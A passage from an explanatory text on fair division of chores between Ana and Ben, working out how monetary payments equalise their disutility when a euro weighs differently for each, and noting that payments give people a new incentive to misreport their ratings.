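These calculations assume that one unit of money offsets one point of disutility for everyone, which is doubtful if people's incomes differ. Suppose that each euro Ana pays raises her disutility by k points, while each euro Ben receives lowers his by one point. The payment that makes their disutilities equal is then t = 30/(k + 1).

| Cost to Ana of paying one euro | Ana pays | Each ends up at |
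|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | €20 | 20 |
| 1 point | €15 | 25 |
| 2.25 points | €9.23 | 30.8 |
| 4 points | €6 | 34 |

Ana does better by paying than by taking over some of Ben's turns at task two only if each euro she pays adds less than 2.25 points to her disutility. This threshold is the ratio of her rating for task two (90) to his (40). If she is short of money, she would do better to take the extra turns.

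The group can't estimate k from ratings of tasks, but it could add a sum of money to the comparisons by asking each person how many times she would do a task to avoid paying €20. Her answer would put money on the same scale as her tasks.

Payments also create a new reason to misreport. If Ben rated both tasks at 50 instead of 60 and 40, an outside payer would give him 40 instead of 30. His true burden after payment would be zero, while Ana's would still be 10.
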